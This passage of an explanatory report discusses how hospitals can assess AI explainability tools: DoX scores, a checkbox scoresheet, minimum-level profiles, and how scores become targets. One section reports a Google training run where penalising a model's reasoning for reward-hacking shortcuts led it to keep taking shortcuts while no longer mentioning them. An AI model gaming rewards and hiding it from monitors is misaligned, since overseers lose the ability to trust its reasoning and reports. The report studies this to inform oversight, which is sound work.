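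The last step also involves weights, because the software averages over the types of question and so gives "whose" as much weight as "why". Sovrano and Vitali call this "naive" and cite research suggesting that "why" matters most, but they think equal weights are probably the only objective solution. Equal weights are easy to reproduce, but they are still a judgement about what readers need, and probably a poor one for a discharge clinician.

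A buyer would also have trouble setting a pass mark. *How to Quantify the Degree of Explainability* (Sovrano and Vitali, 2022) reported a score of 40.12 for the heart tool with its explanations. A later version of their software, which removed duplicates better, gave the same tool 0.84 using the same language model. Adding the explanations raised the score by 45% in the earlier version and roughly tripled it in the later one. A contract that required "a DoX of at least 20" would be meaningless unless it also specified the software version, the language model and the list of aspects.

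A separate score for each type of question may be more useful than an average. If the readmission tool's manual scores well on "what" questions but close to zero on "in what case" questions, its writers probably didn't explain when the tool fails.

### A scoresheet without a total

Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025), in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, give up the total altogether. Their one-page form is a list of boxes and short answers, so readers can see which kinds of explanation a system offers. It covers:

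- access to the source code, the training data, the developers and trusted experts in the field where people use the system
- how reliably the explanations match the system's real reasons ("low" or "high"), and what the developers did to ensure this
- information about the whole system, including how it works, how well it works and where it shouldn't be used
- features of individual explanations, such as whether users can ask follow-up questions and whether the explanation includes the system's confidence
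- the questions that the system can answer, such as "why?", "why not?", "what if?" and "how could the result have been different?"
- whether the system produces explanations automatically or a person has to assemble them

Before filling in the form, the assessor identifies who needs explanations, what their goals are and how much risk is acceptable. The assessor then ticks a box such as "how does the system work?" only if the information is adequate for those people. An elderly person with a robot at home needs less detail than the agency that certifies the robot.

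Winikoff and colleagues filled in the form for six systems. ChatGPT, which they used to plan sightseeing, could answer many types of question, but they found no information on any steps to make its explanations match its real reasons. By contrast, a service robot's log allowed reliable answers to many questions, but its developers had to put those answers together by hand. Averaging these strengths and weaknesses into one score would hide what a buyer most needs to know about each system.

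The hospital's two displays would get almost identical forms, since both automatically answer "why?" about one patient by naming inputs. The forms would differ mainly in reliability, where display B's explanations should be rated "low" because, in the invented deletion test, removing the inputs it named changed the prediction no more than removing random ones. The forms would also show that neither display answers "what if?", which a clinician might well ask.

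A tick on the form shows that an explanation exists but doesn't show whether anybody understands it. An assessor may also have to rely on the developers' claim that the explanation is reliable, though Winikoff and colleagues suggest testing this by experiment. The assessor finds two situations in which the system behaves differently, then checks whether the explanation mentions only features that the two share. If so, it can't fully explain the difference. So far, only Winikoff and colleagues have used the form, so nobody knows whether two independent assessors would fill it in the same way. The form seems most useful before a study, when the hospital is drawing up its requirements or narrowing down a long list of products.

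### The case for a number, and the case for minimum levels

Buyers have good reasons to want a single number. A hospital that compares ten products on eight measures has 80 results to weigh, and few committees will do so consistently. A public buyer may have to announce in advance how it will rank bids, and a fixed formula makes it harder to choose a favourite first and find reasons afterwards. Standards bodies have a similar interest. Sovrano and colleagues expect metrics to help define the explainability measures a standard adopts and later check whether a product follows the standard.

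The best argument for a single score is that somebody has to choose one display. A committee that looks at separate results still combines them, using weights that nobody states. A published formula lets others see the weights and object to them.

That is a strong argument for publishing the weights, but the total can still mislead. Suppose a redesign of display A raises its usability score from 66 to 78 but lowers clinicians' correct predictions of the tool's behavior from 72% to 60%. The total stays at 68.5, even though the clinicians now predict no better than colleagues who have no explanation.

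Alternatively, the hospital can use a profile, reporting each result separately and setting a minimum for each. Here is a profile for the two displays, with invented results and minimums.

| Measure | Minimum | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in correct predictions over no explanation | 5 points | 12 | 2 |
| Adopted right advice | 60% | 70% | 85% |
| Resisted wrong advice | 50% | 65% | 35% |
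| Usability (SUS) | 60 | 66 | 81 |
| Fall in predicted risk after removing the top three inputs | more than 6 points, the fall for random inputs | 31 | 5 |

Display B fails on three of the five measures, and a developer can see at once what needs fixing. (The deletion results come from only one patient.)

The law doesn't set minimum levels, so the hospital has to justify each one. Some have a natural basis, such as the result for random inputs or the smallest gain that would be worth the clinicians' reading time. Others depend on how much harm a mistake would do. A sharp limit can also pass one display and fail another that is practically equal, since 90 cases of wrong advice are too few to distinguish 49% from 51%. The hospital could require the whole confidence interval to lie above the minimum. If the cases were independent, Display A's interval for resisting wrong advice would run from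 about 55% to 75%, so it would still pass. Display B's would run from about 25% to 45%.

Several displays may also pass, or none may. If several pass, choosing among them by total score is fairly harmless, because the hospital has already rejected any display it considers unacceptable. It should then try a range of weights. If one display wins under all the weights the committee considers reasonable, the committee doesn't need to agree on exact weights. If the winner keeps changing, the displays are about equally good for the hospital's purposes, and it might as well choose by price.

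### When the score becomes a target

People behave differently once a score affects their pay or their chances of winning a contract. Jacobs and Wallach discuss American school districts that rated teachers by changes in their students' test scores. One experienced and respected teacher got 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Some districts used such scores to decide whom to keep, and teachers responded by teaching to the test. Jacobs and Wallach therefore count the consequences of using a measure as part of its validity.

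A training process can adapt to a target in the same way, without anyone intending it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an example from Google. During training, a language model gets a reward for good answers and sometimes learns shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the task properly. In one training run, a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

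The model openly discussed shortcuts 61% less, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought it was behaving much better.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% during the run. If these signs are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the beginning there were 126 at the end, and the number the model left unmentioned rose from 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, the model discussed shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This suggests that the penalty made the model mention shortcuts less often. The first run was small and not part of any released model,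 so the exact figures may not carry over to larger runs. Dragan and Popa give the episode as a reason why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

The readmission tool's vendor could produce a similar result even with good intentions. If its payment depends on the average of the ratings and usability, the easiest way to raise that average is to make display B's text smoother and more confident. If payment depends on DoX, the vendor can raise the score by adding text. Even a prediction test becomes easier to pass if the vendor knows which patients will be in it and designs the display around them.

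Google could detect the problem because it compared the model's reasoning with its solutions. The hospital similarly needs to compare the vendor's score with something the vendor isn't trying to improve. It could choose new patients for each round of testing, run the deletion test itself, and keep at least one measure out of the payment formula. If the paid score then rises while the unpaid measure stays flat or falls, the hospital should suspect that the vendor has improved the score more than the explanations.
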